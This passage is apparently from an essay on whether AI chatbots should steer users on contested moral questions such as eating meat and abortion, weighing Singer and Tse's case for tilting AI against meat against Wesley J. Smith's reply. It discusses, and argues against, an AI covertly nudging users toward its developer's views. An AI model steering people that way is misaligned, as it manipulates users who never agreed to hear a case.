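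Harm prevention can't settle whether an AI system should steer people against abortion, because both sides think they are preventing harm. Opponents of abortion believe it kills someone, much as Singer and Tse believe the meat industry makes billions of animals suffer. A developer who accepted Singer and Tse's argument for tilting an AI system against meat would have to explain why an anti-abortion developer could not tilt one against abortion. Both would see themselves as acting for victims who can't speak for themselves, and would be opposing a practice that is legal in many places and that many decent people accept.

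In Humanize's *Peter Singer Decries AI "Speciesism"* (2025), the conservative writer Wesley J. Smith replied to the two men that Singer should develop his own AI if he wants one that shares his views. Smith added that it would be "a propaganda machine", but it need not be if it openly advertised itself as vegan, because people who chose it would have agreed to hear its case. The Catholic speaker could likewise choose a chatbot that shared her faith. An ordinary chatbot could answer a request for a dinner idea with one meat dish and one lentil dish, and ask which the family prefers.
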